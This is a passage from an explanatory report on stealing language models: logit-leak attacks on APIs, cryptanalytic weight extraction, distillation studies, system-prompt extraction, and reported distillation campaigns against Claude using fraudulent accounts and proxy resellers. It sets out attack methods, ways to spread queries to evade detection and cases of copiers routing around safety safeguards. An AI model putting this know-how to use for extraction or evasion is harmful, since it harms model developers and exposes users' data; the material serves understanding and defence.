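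Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, discovered the same weakness at about the same time. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the singular values dropped sharply between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They still estimated the hidden size at about 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and faulty outputs could only have raised the count. Open models with that hidden size use around 7 billion parameters for each token, so the researchers inferred that this model probably did too.

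The measurement supports an upper limit of about 4,650 better than a value of 4,096. For 4,096 to be correct, about 500 of the 6,000 outputs would have to be faulty. OpenAI also does not always use powers of two, since the figure for babbage-002 is 1,536. The number that OpenAI confirmed to the other team could help settle the question, but it is unpublished.

### How far API restrictions help

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the team warned them. OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returned, so a customer could no longer boost an unlikely token and read its score.

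This made the attack more expensive but did not end it. For prompt A, the toy model gives "table" the highest logit, 3, and "order" a logit of 2. If the attacker boosts "order" by 0.9, the model still answers "table", but if he boosts it by 1.1, the model answers "order". He therefore knows that the gap is about 1 without seeing any probability. Carlini and colleagues' best version of this search took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with one query for every four logits before. They put the overall increase in cost at about tenfold, which would raise their estimate for the last layer of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct from $2,000 to $20,000, an amount a rival company could easily afford.

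An API can leak logits even when it returns very little. Suppose it shows only the probability of the likeliest token, and customers can only lower a token's logit by 1. The likeliest token has a probability of 0.5, and the attacker wants to find the probability of another token, which is 0.1. When he lowers that token's logit, its probability falls and the others rise, which brings the likeliest token to 0.534. He can calculate the 0.1 from the size of that rise. The results are much less precise than with the top five log-probabilities, though, and he may have to repeat queries.

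Finlayson and colleagues thought removing logit bias altogether would be an effective defence, since they knew of no way to recover full outputs without it. Customers would lose a tool for steering the model's wording, though a list of forbidden tokens could replace part of it without helping the attacker. Carlini and colleagues are less sure that removal would be enough in the long run. They suggest that other settings, such as the one that controls how randomly the model picks its words, may also leak logits.

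Another defence is to add random noise to the logits. In Khilar's simulation, which used a hidden vector of 64 numbers, an attacker could still recover the hidden size when the noise was about as large as the logits themselves, so a developer can't count on noise to conceal it. The error in the recovered W did grow in proportion to the noise, so noise can obscure the weights, but it also makes the model's answers worse. To conceal the hidden size, the developer can add dummy dimensions to the last layer and feed them random numbers. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden size of 1,024.

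Developers could also cap the number of logit-bias queries for each prompt. But an attacker can spread queries over many accounts, so developers would have to track prompts across all of them. This record would be a privacy risk to honest customers.

### Why the method stops at the last layer

The calculation works because W is linear. The layers below it include nonlinear ones, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the calculation to them. Khilar argues that the outputs lack the information needed to go further, whatever the technique. In a toy model with one layer below the last, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix could change without affecting any output, because no possible input made use of them. An attacker who sees only the outputs cannot recover such weights, but doesn't need them to make a working copy. Khilar's result therefore limits exact recovery more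 than copying, and it has not been proved for realistic models.

Outside language models, researchers have recovered whole networks of several layers. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treated the network as a cipher and its weights as the secret key. The target networks used ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. The output of such a network consists of straight pieces joined at bends, with a bend wherever a neuron switches on.

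A network with one input and one neuron might compute f(x) = 3 × max(0, 2x − 1). An attacker who tries one value of x after another sees zero up to x = 0.5 and then a line with slope 6. He learns from the bend where the neuron switches on. He can learn only the product of the weights 3 and 2 from the slope, but he doesn't need the separate weights, because the network 6 × max(0, x − 0.5) behaves identically. With several inputs, he compares how much the slope changes in each direction to find the ratios between the neuron's weights. Once he knows all the neurons in the first layer, he can calculate what enters the second layer and start on that layer.

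The attacker must also find out on which side of its bend each neuron is active. The 2020 attack needed a manageable number of queries, but it searched through the possible combinations of sides. A layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ combinations, so the search required an impossible amount of computing for larger networks. Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, found a way to avoid this search. They demonstrated it on an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters. LLaMA's 7-billion-parameter version is nearly 6,000 times as large.

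Carlini and colleagues point out other differences besides size. A language model accepts tokens, so an attacker can't change its input by a thousandth and see how the output changes. It also uses smoother functions than ReLU, contains components such as attention (which lets the model combine information from different tokens), and returns numbers of limited precision.

Work in 2025 and 2026 has reduced several of these differences. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) addresses end-to-end extraction of deeper networks. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to a variant of ReLU and reports that, in theory, the attack remains practical when the API returns only the highest few scores. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026)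 deals with a component that many current language models contain, but the attack requires access to that component in isolation.

A few months later, *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (3 December 2026) recovered the weights of a complete block, the unit that language models repeat, up to changes that make no difference to the output. This was harder because the block's second half receives numbers that already depend on the unknown weights in the first half, and the attacker sees only the combined result. The attacker chooses the block's inputs and sees its outputs, whereas Khilar's attacker sees only a whole model's final outputs, so the two results don't contradict each other. A commercial model stacks dozens of blocks and calculates with rounded numbers. The paper leaves restricted outputs and this ordinary low precision to later work.

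The evidence on attacks that use only labels is less settled. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, presented an attack whose running time should grow moderately with the size of the network. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) question this in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) offers a newer method. Kurian and Aysu proposed training networks to resist cryptanalytic extraction, but *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes how to defeat this defense.

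### What a thief gains from one layer

The last layer of LLaMA's 7-billion-parameter version has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, which is less than 2% of the model. A thief can't generate text with this layer alone, because it only turns hidden vectors into scores for words, and computing the hidden vector for a new prompt requires all the earlier layers. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer, and Finlayson and colleagues do not think that knowing a model's hidden size would help a competitor improve its own model.

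The attacker does learn the model's hidden size, which is a clue to how many parameters the model has and so to what it costs to run. A competitor may want to know this when it sets its prices. The singular values of ada and babbage also showed which of two common scaling methods OpenAI had used. These trade secrets have modest value, and they go out of date when the developer replaces the model.

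The low-dimensional space that contains a model's outputs also works as a signature. Finlayson and colleagues found that they could match a full set of output scores to the exact training checkpoint of a small open model. Customers could use this to detect that a provider has replaced the model they pay for without telling them, or is selling an open model under its own name. For this reason, the three researchers would prefer that developers not fix the leak. Their argument is reasonable as long as attackers can't calculate parameters beyond the last layer, but the work on complete blocks makes that assumption less safe than it was in 2024.

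The most useful gain for a thief may be that he can collect data with fewer calls. Once he knows columns A and B of the toy model, he can use the scores for "refund" and "order" to calculate the other three for any new prompt. For a model the size of gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this reduces the calls needed for a full set of scores from 20,000 to 800. Full scores contain more information than the single word the model picks, and they are useful for training another model to imitate it. But a thief can also train an imitation on plain text answers, which are available from every chatbot even when access to logits is restricted.

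## Copying a model's behaviour by training on its answers

In distillation, the copier trains a student model on the teacher's text answers. The student is often an open model that anyone can download.

### The procedure

Suppose a rival wants a cheap model that handles furniture complaints as well as the one behind Larkfield's assistant. He writes 1,000 complaints, or has a model write them, sends them to the developer's API and saves the answers. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, write such a collection as

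D = {(qᵢ, rᵢ)}, i = 1, …, B

Here qᵢ is a query, rᵢ is the answer the copier trains on, and B is the query budget, the number of requests he may send. He trains the student on D and then tests it on questions not in D.

The choice of queries largely determines what the student can learn. If the queries are all complaints about table legs, the answers won't show the student how the teacher writes software. Whoever is copying the model may also edit the answers before training, for example by deleting refusals or keeping only the final result.

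The attacker can test the student for capability, meaning how well it solves tasks, and for fidelity, meaning how closely its answers resemble the teacher's. Suppose a customer asks what six chairs cost at $17 each, and the teacher writes three friendly sentences that end in $102. A student that replies only "$102" is just as capable on this question but has low fidelity, while one that writes three very similar sentences ending in $112 has high fidelity but gets the answer wrong.

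### What the training loss rewards

Training changes the student's parameters, θ, to make a number called the loss as small as possible. For text, the usual loss is the negative log-likelihood of the teacher's answers:

L(θ) = − Σᵢ Σₜ log p(rᵢₜ | qᵢ, rᵢ₁, …, rᵢ₍ₜ₋₁₎; θ)

In this formula, rᵢₜ is token t of answer i, and p is the probability the student assigns to that token given the query and the teacher's preceding tokens. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and an unlikely one adds a lot. The sum leaves out the query's tokens, so the student learns to answer complaints rather than write them.

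Suppose the teacher's answer is "Your refund is $80", and each word counts as one token.

| Token | Probability before training | Loss | Probability after training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| refund | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| is | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| $80 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| Total | | 3.9 | | 2.6 |

The loss has fallen by a third, yet the student is no more likely to get the amount right. The phrase "Your refund is" appears in many answers, so the student learns it quickly. The amount is different each time, and the student has to infer it from the complaint.

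If the loss fell to zero, the student would reproduce every answer in D. It could do so by learning the teacher's method, finding another method or memorising the answers. Only the first two would help it with new questions. The loss does not measure whether answers are correct, so the student is also trained to reproduce the teacher's mistakes. Each answer is also a single sample, so if the teacher gave two words similar probabilities, the answer contains only one of them, whereas a full set of logits would reveal both.

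### Copies of classifiers

Early copiers targeted classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) assumed a copier who did not know an image classifier's training images, its design or even what its categories meant. The copier sent it photographs from a general collection and trained a new network on the probabilities it returned. One target recognised 200 species of birds, and only 1% of those categories appeared in a collection of 1.2 million photographs used for queries. Randomly chosen photographs still produced copies that performed well. A version that favoured photographs on which the target was confident or the copy still disagreed with it needed fewer queries in some settings. A reasonable copy of a popular commercial image-analysis service cost as little as $30. The method remains a standard test, and *Model Stealing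 Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses it as one of two attacks.

In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019), Krishna, Tomar and colleagues copied text classifiers and question-answering models built on BERT, a language model Google had released publicly. Their queries were either random strings of words or text from Wikipedia, altered to fit the task.

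| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Original's score | Copy, random words | Copy, Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a review positive? | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 91.4 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 |
| Find the answer in a passage | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Answer yes or no from a passage | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1 | training failed | 66.8 |

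The scores are percentages of correct answers, except on the task of finding an answer in a passage, where they measure overlap with the correct words. For the other three tasks, the team repeated the Wikipedia attack with an API that returned only the chosen label, without probabilities, and accuracy fell by less than one point. In the experiments of Tramèr and colleagues, by contrast, copying a small model took many more queries when probabilities were withheld.

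The yes-or-no task shows why scores in such tables should be compared with a baseline. A program that always gave the more common answer would have scored 62.1%. The original scored 76.1%, 14 points above that baseline, while the copy scored 66.8%, less than 5 points above it. With 50 times as many queries, at a cost of $516, the copy reached 72.7%, nearly 11 points above the baseline. On the review task, the copy reached 89.6% with only a tenth of the queries, which cost about $6.

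The copiers also had a large advantage because they started from the same public BERT model as the original's owner. BERT already contained most of what either model had learned about English, so the copiers only needed the queries to capture how the owner had adapted it to one task.

### Style and ability in chatbots

In March 2023 Stanford researchers used the method to build a general assistant, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). They gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003 175 tasks with answers, all written by people, and had it produce 52,000 more for less than $500. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on these examples, which took three hours on eight rented processors and cost less than $100. The five student authors compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model wrote which, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's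 89 times.

With 179 comparisons, chance can shift the result by about seven percentage points in either direction, so the result is weaker evidence of equality than it looks. Many of the tasks were also ones where a fluent answer makes a good impression, such as writing an e-mail. Taori and colleagues noticed that Alpaca seemed to invent facts more often than its teacher. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, but the capital has been Dodoma since 1974.

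Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, examined whether such copies were as good as they seemed. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens from conversations with ChatGPT. Users had already posted these conversations online, so the researchers did not have to query OpenAI's API for them. Crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts and judged about 70% of the copy's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

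Tests with known answers gave a very different result. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The broad training data were the posted conversations, and the narrow data were 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the test at the team's request.

| Model | Before copying | After broad data | After narrow data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
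| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | | |

Broad imitation made the students sound like ChatGPT but made them less accurate about facts. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained student did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained one 81%. A second answer from ChatGPT itself would have been a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the student's explanation of a technical distinction in machine learning had the same layout as ChatGPT's but was completely wrong. This fits the refund example, since every answer repeats the layout and tone but not the facts.

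Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its abilities from pre-training, the long first phase in which it learns from an enormous amount of text. A small amount of later training mainly changes how it presents what it has already learned. They also warned that imitating a more knowledgeable teacher model may do harm by training the student model to guess. If the student hasn't learned who sang a certain song, it can still reduce its loss by confidently naming somebody.

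The results on narrow tasks complicate the claim that students copy only style. With 6,000 examples, the larger student closed 7 points of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT. A rival who wants only a good complaints assistant also has a narrow task, and has little need for the copy to do anything else. Gudibande and colleagues thought that a company with a much better base model was fairly safe, but that a company relying on its own data to fine-tune somebody else's model was easier to imitate.

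### What reasoning traces changed

The copied models of 2023 learned from finished answers. Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before they answer, and a copier who obtains these steps has much better training material. If a problem takes ten steps to solve, a weak student model is unlikely to predict the final number from the question alone, and training on that number may just lead it to memorise the answer. When the text includes all ten steps, the student can learn how each follows from the one before, because the loss covers the method as well as the result. After training, the student also writes out its own steps and so spends more computation on hard problems.

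DeepSeek demonstrated the effect in January 2025 with its own model, R1, as the teacher. It trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them containing reasoning. A student built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba scored 72.6% on a 2024 American mathematics competition for school pupils. DeepSeek also trained the same Qwen model through reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for solving problems, and that version scored only 47.0%.

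Distillation can therefore transfer problem-solving ability, although the 2023 experiments had found that it did not. Several conditions had changed besides the presence of reasoning. The Qwen student started out much more capable than LLaMA, and mathematics depends less on stored facts than Natural Questions does. The training set was also much larger. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that R1's fine-tuning data came to 6.4 billion tokens, more than 40 times the largest set that Gudibande and colleagues used. Their view that the student's base model matters a great deal has held up better than their doubts about imitation.

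Many American developers now hide their models' reasoning because a competitor could train on it. According to CNAS, copiers can still trick some models into revealing it. Even when that fails, they can collect the worked solutions in a model's visible answers, though these are usually shorter than the hidden reasoning and leave out the false starts.

### Four uses of a teacher

A developer with access to a stronger model can use it as a teacher at several points in training. After pre-training, the developer's own model goes through post-training, in which it imitates high-quality solutions and then practises on difficult problems by reinforcement learning. CNAS describes four uses of a teacher across these phases.

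The teacher can write synthetic data, such as new tasks, scenarios and solutions. Developers need this data because the internet has a limited supply of good text. They can request exactly what their own model lacks, for example 10,000 examples of finding a fault in a database program.

It can supply reasoning traces, which go into pre-training or into the imitation stage.

A strong model can clean data that the developer already has. If 50,000 of a million worked solutions contain a subtle mistake, a student model trained on the whole set will learn some of the mistakes. The strong model can read the solutions and mark the faulty ones for removal, along with duplicates and junk.

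The model being copied can also grade the student's attempts at problems during reinforcement learning, to decide which deserve a reward. CNAS contrasts checking that 1 + 2 = 3, which a simple program can do, with checking a large body of code converted into another programming language, where only a very capable model can judge whether every connected feature still works.

Cleaning and grading do not fit the procedure described above, because the student does not have to imitate the teacher's text. The teacher may return only a word or a score, and the student learns from its own successful attempts or from someone else's solutions. Gudibande and colleagues regarded the teacher's ability as a rough upper limit for imitation. A student that learns from grades could in principle surpass the teacher, because recognising a good solution is often easier than producing one. The number of tokens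 a copier collects is also a poor measure of their usefulness, since a one-word verdict on a long program may be more useful than a page of prose.

CNAS wants the American government to act against copying by Chinese companies, and it presents these uses as a serious threat. But it concedes that nobody has measured how much they contribute. Measuring this directly would require training the same large model twice, with and without the teacher's material, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

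### Six methods compared

Experiments on small students are affordable, and one by Liu and colleagues compared six copying methods using the same teacher, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the same student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has about a ninth as many parameters. Each method was limited to 1,000 queries and used only the text of the teacher's answers. Most of the queries came from a pool of 100,000. Real users had sent 80% of the pool to chatbots, and the rest came from public question sets on mathematics, science and general knowledge.

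SeqKD simply trains the student to imitate the teacher's answers, using the loss given above. Model Leeching puts questions into a template, extracts the final answer from each reply and trains only on that. QEDKS starts with three questions and generates the rest from templates and the teacher's latest replies. The other three methods also use the student's own answers. SODA trains the student to prefer the teacher's answer to its own. LoRD repeatedly compares pairs of the student's attempts with the teacher's answer. GAD trains another model to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's, while training the student to produce answers that this model mistakes for the teacher's.

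The team measured capability as the average accuracy on six public tests. It measured fidelity by comparing the student's and teacher's answers to 3,000 other prompts, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical and 0 means about as similar as unrelated texts. Repetition is the share of four-word sequences in an answer that repeat earlier ones.

| Method | Average accuracy | Fidelity | Repetition |
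|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 61.12% | 0.338 | 12% |
| SeqKD (plain imitation) | 61.10% | 0.337 | 12% |
| Model Leeching | 61.05% | 0.073 | 6% |
| QEDKS | 59.10% | 0.349 | 12% |
| LoRD | 57.41% | 0.289 | 19% |
| GAD | 55.80% | 0.148 | 56% |

The differences among the top three are too small to mean anything. Plain imitation did as well as any of the more elaborate methods and better than three of them. Model Leeching had the same accuracy but far lower fidelity, probably because its student had learned to give bare answers such as "$102". GAD scored highest on school mathematics (86.1%) and lowest on a broad test of knowledge (35.1%), so the averages hide large differences between tests.

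Liu and colleagues also varied the number of queries for four of the methods. The table gives accuracy, with fidelity in brackets.

| Method | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.7% (0.343) | 61.1% (0.337) | 60.5% (0.139) |
| SODA | 60.9% (0.344) | 61.1% (0.338) | 61.4% (0.159) |
| Model Leeching | 61.7% (0.337) | 61.1% (0.073) | 56.3% (−0.009) |
| QEDKS | 59.9% (0.350) | 59.1% (0.349) | 57.7% (0.350) |

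Using a hundred times as many queries raised SODA's accuracy by half a point and made the other three methods worse. With 10,000 queries, the students trained by SeqKD and SODA also began to repeat themselves, with repeats making up more than 40% of their four-word sequences. This looks more like a fault in the training than a lack of useful information in the answers. These results therefore don't show that large collections are useless, especially given DeepSeek's success with 800,000 examples.

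### What the student could do before training

None of these scores shows how much the student learned from the teacher. Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, define the copier's gain as a difference:

gain = score after B queries − score before any queries

Liu and colleagues do not report how the untrained 8-billion-parameter student scored on their six tests, so it is unknown how much the training contributed to the 61.1%. There are signs that it contributed very little.

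SeqKD adjusted the student once for every 32 answers and went through the data once, so 100 answers allowed only three or four small adjustments. The student's score after 100 queries, 60.7%, should therefore be close to its score before training. If so, plain imitation with 1,000 queries added about 0.4 percentage points. Fidelity did not rise. The student probably resembled the teacher from the start because Meta had made both.

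*Llamba* (2025), a study of a different kind of language model, reports scores of 55.1%, 79.3%, 68.0% and 73.9% on four of the six tests for what appears to be the same untrained student. After plain imitation, Liu and colleagues' student scored 51.9%, 72.2%, 58.6% and 67.3% on the same tests. The two teams ran the tests differently, so subtracting one set of scores from the other would be wrong, but the comparison does not suggest that the student improved.

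SeqKD may have ranked near the top because it barely changed a student that was already good, while LoRD and GAD changed it more and made it worse. Model Leeching and QEDKS used ten times SeqKD's learning rate and went through the data twice, so comparing them with SeqKD doesn't isolate the effect of choosing better queries.

The results for another pair of models support this reading. Liu and colleagues also tested their defences with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student that had not yet learned to follow instructions, and so had more to gain. For this pair they did measure the student before training, and it chose the same answer as the teacher on 27.8% of 508 multiple-choice questions. After plain imitation the figure was 25.2%, and after QEDKS 46.7%. QEDKS also gave higher accuracy than plain imitation on the six tests, 63.3% compared with 57.6%,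 whereas with the Llama models its accuracy had been lower. A thousand queries can evidently transfer some of the teacher's behaviour when the student has room to improve and the training is strong enough.

### Stealing an application's hidden instructions

A competitor of Larkfield may not need to train anything, because Larkfield rents its model and the competitor can rent the same one. Larkfield's assistant differs from others built on that model partly because of its written instructions, the text that the server places before each complaint. If the assistant reveals them, the competitor can paste them into their own application and get much the same behaviour. This takes only a few requests, whereas training Alpaca took 52,000 examples.

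*Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) tested 11 language models with hidden instructions from three sources and found that simple text requests revealed the instructions with high probability. A model can also invent plausible instructions, which would mislead a thief, but the paper showed that the thief can usually tell the real text from an invention. Developers have since trained their models to resist such requests, so the 2023 success rates may not apply to current products.

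The thief does not get the document store, the access tokens or any customer's data this way, unless Larkfield carelessly put them in the instructions. Larkfield bears the loss, while the model's developer gains another paying customer. The harm depends on what else Larkfield has. A company with good supplier records and a well-tested refund system loses a few weeks of work, but one whose whole product is a page of instructions for a rented model could lose its advantage in an afternoon.

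## Large-scale copying of commercial models, 2024 to 2026

Liu and colleagues allowed most copying methods 1,000 queries, which one customer could send in an afternoon. American developers accuse Chinese companies of sending many millions of queries to their models. Most published figures concern Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese company that wants Claude's answers in bulk must get around this restriction.

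### How copiers get access

People copying a model usually reach it through a proxy reseller, which Chinese users call a transfer station. These resellers work like the reverse proxies that resell stolen API keys, but they also open accounts under false identities, often with fake or stolen payment cards. The developer can see which account sent a request, but not which of the reseller's customers made it. If the reseller has bought Larkfield's stolen key, some of the requests will appear to come from Larkfield.

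CNAS describes a well-developed trade in access to commercial models. Two free Chinese programs, One-API and New-API, manage a pool of API keys, spread requests across it and bill the customers. Sellers offer access on the shopping sites Taobao and Xianyu, and the largest seller of Claude access has completed more than 50,000 transactions. One reseller, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary expenses, so it evidently expects AI developers to close its accounts. Many customers are programmers and researchers who only want to use a model they can't buy directly. Their requests for code and translations make requests from someone copying a model harder to find.

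A copier can also use a cloud platform. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out other companies' models on their own machines. A request for Claude through Amazon's service goes to Amazon, which promises customers not to share their prompts or the answers with the model's developer. Routing services such as OpenRouter offer many companies' models through one interface and can forward requests under their own credentials. A copier can also run routing software such as LiteLLM on his own computer, so no outside company has a record that links all his requests to him.

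A copier can split his requests among several companies so that none of them can see that the requests belong together. Suppose he wants 900,000 answers from one model. He sends a third of his requests through a reseller with 3,000 accounts, a third through a cloud platform and a third through a routing service. The developer sees the reseller's accounts as 3,000 customers who each send 100 requests. The cloud company sees 300,000 requests, but it earns money from them and has promised to keep their contents private. The routing service knows who its customer is but has no duty to tell anyone.

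CNAS sorts the clues into the content of the prompts, the customer's identity, the network address and the customer's behaviour over time. A reseller can disguise all of these except the prompts, because the model needs them to answer. But a single prompt rarely looks suspicious. The companies could find more campaigns by combining their records, though CNAS reports that uncertainty about privacy and antitrust law slows this down.

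### The first disclosures

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the first detailed figures in February 2026. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

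DeepSeek was the best known of the three but accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. Its share may still have been valuable, because DeepSeek used some of it to have Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, where even a one-word verdict is useful. DeepSeek also had Claude write harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek did this to train its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects.

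MiniMax concentrated on programming and the use of software tools. Anthropic discovered the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

OpenAI made similar accusations in a memo the same month. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), which covers an April White House memo, lists DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax among the companies that OpenAI and Anthropic had accused. According to CNAS, OpenAI noticed that copiers changed their methods whenever it added protections. Google reported more than 100,000 prompts in a single campaign to extract a model's reasoning. CNAS notes that Google did not explicitly identify who was responsible, but the same CNAS paper also lists Google among the companies that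 attributed campaigns to particular Chinese entities.

### The figures of June and September

In a letter to US senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren on 10 June, Anthropic accused the Chinese technology company Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. This account comes from IT之家's *又双标？Anthropic指责阿里巴巴蒸馏其AI* (2026), a Chinese news item based on a CNBC report.

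Three months later, Anthropic published much larger numbers in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Each daily average in the last column is the total divided by the number of days, assuming that "May to July" means all 92 days.

| Company (its models) | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
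| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (GLM) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

These add up to about 190 million. Anthropic also accused SenseTime and, again, MiniMax, but gave no totals for them.

The two Alibaba figures overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. They are compatible if most of the copying took place after the letter. Subtracting all 28.8 million exchanges in the letter from the later count leaves at least 122 million for the 56 days from 6 June to 31 July. That is about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the period the letter covered. This average is possible, since Anthropic puts the peak at nearly 3 million a day. Anthropic may also have traced older requests to Alibaba after it wrote the letter, in which case the campaign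 grew less sharply than this calculation implies.

The account numbers are harder to reconcile. The figure in the letter is about 25,000. In September, Anthropic described a first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, which it banned, and a second pool to which Alibaba then moved, but did not give the second pool's size. On the busiest day, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests, or roughly 850 each. A program that writes software might send that many requests in a day, though a person chatting never would.

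For the same reason, the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a copier learned. A program working on a coding task may send the model dozens of requests as it opens files, runs tests and corrects mistakes. If an average task took 50 exchanges, Alibaba's 151 million would cover about 3 million tasks. That would still be a very large collection, but comparing 151 million exchanges directly with the 800,000 worked examples that DeepSeek used to train its small models would be misleading.

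According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude's answers to train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of Qwen, and used Claude to develop its training software. Several of the companies got Claude to reveal reasoning that Anthropic normally hides from customers, and saved it as training material. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai outside China, mostly had Claude clean text it had already collected. It also had Claude grade answers and write new tasks, so its campaign included most of the uses of a teacher model that CNAS had described in June.

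Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu also tried to copy American models' skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It started with Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up because Fable's safeguards against hacking spoiled the results. Zhipu's employees then switched to another American company's leading model and used an older Claude model to grade the answers. Anthropic says they chose these two models specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

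### Customers' requests sent on to Claude

A company copying a model needs questions to send it, and if the company runs its own chatbot, its customers supply many realistic ones. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' questions to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers under the name of its own chatbot, Kimi. Moonshot kept at least some of these exchanges and used them for training.

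In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. This comes to fewer than six requests per account per day. Many honest customers send more than that, so a per-account limit on requests would hardly have affected Moonshot.

Anthropic says DeepSeek did the same with selected customers who used its models through coding programs such as Claude Code or OpenCode. Xiaomi's customers, by contrast, seem to have received answers from Xiaomi's own model. Xiaomi stored the conversations and later put them through Claude to produce training data. Most of this began just as a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model was ending, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial to collect conversations from developers abroad. The timing fits, but companies also offer free trials to win customers.

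The relayed requests contained whatever the customers had typed. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company gave Kimi internal code and working credentials from several Chinese companies. Someone handling data for an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry gave DeepSeek working credentials for a government database. Another Kimi user, who Anthropic believes is connected to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data on one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. The Xiaomi conversations included names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users, in at least a dozen languages.

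Like the users of DeepSeek's open database, these people lost control of their data, although in this case nobody broke in. Their messages went from the chatbot company through a proxy reseller to Anthropic, and any of the three could have kept a copy. Anthropic's investigators evidently read some of the messages, since they describe them in a public report. An employer that had approved Kimi because it expected its data to stay with a Chinese company would have been wrong.

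Parts of the report overstate how certain it is that Moonshot deceived its customers. Anthropic writes that Moonshot forwarded requests "silently" and that users thought Kimi was answering, but also that it does not know whether Moonshot notified them. The terms of service might have mentioned outside providers, though few customers would have understood from this that an American competitor would receive their code.

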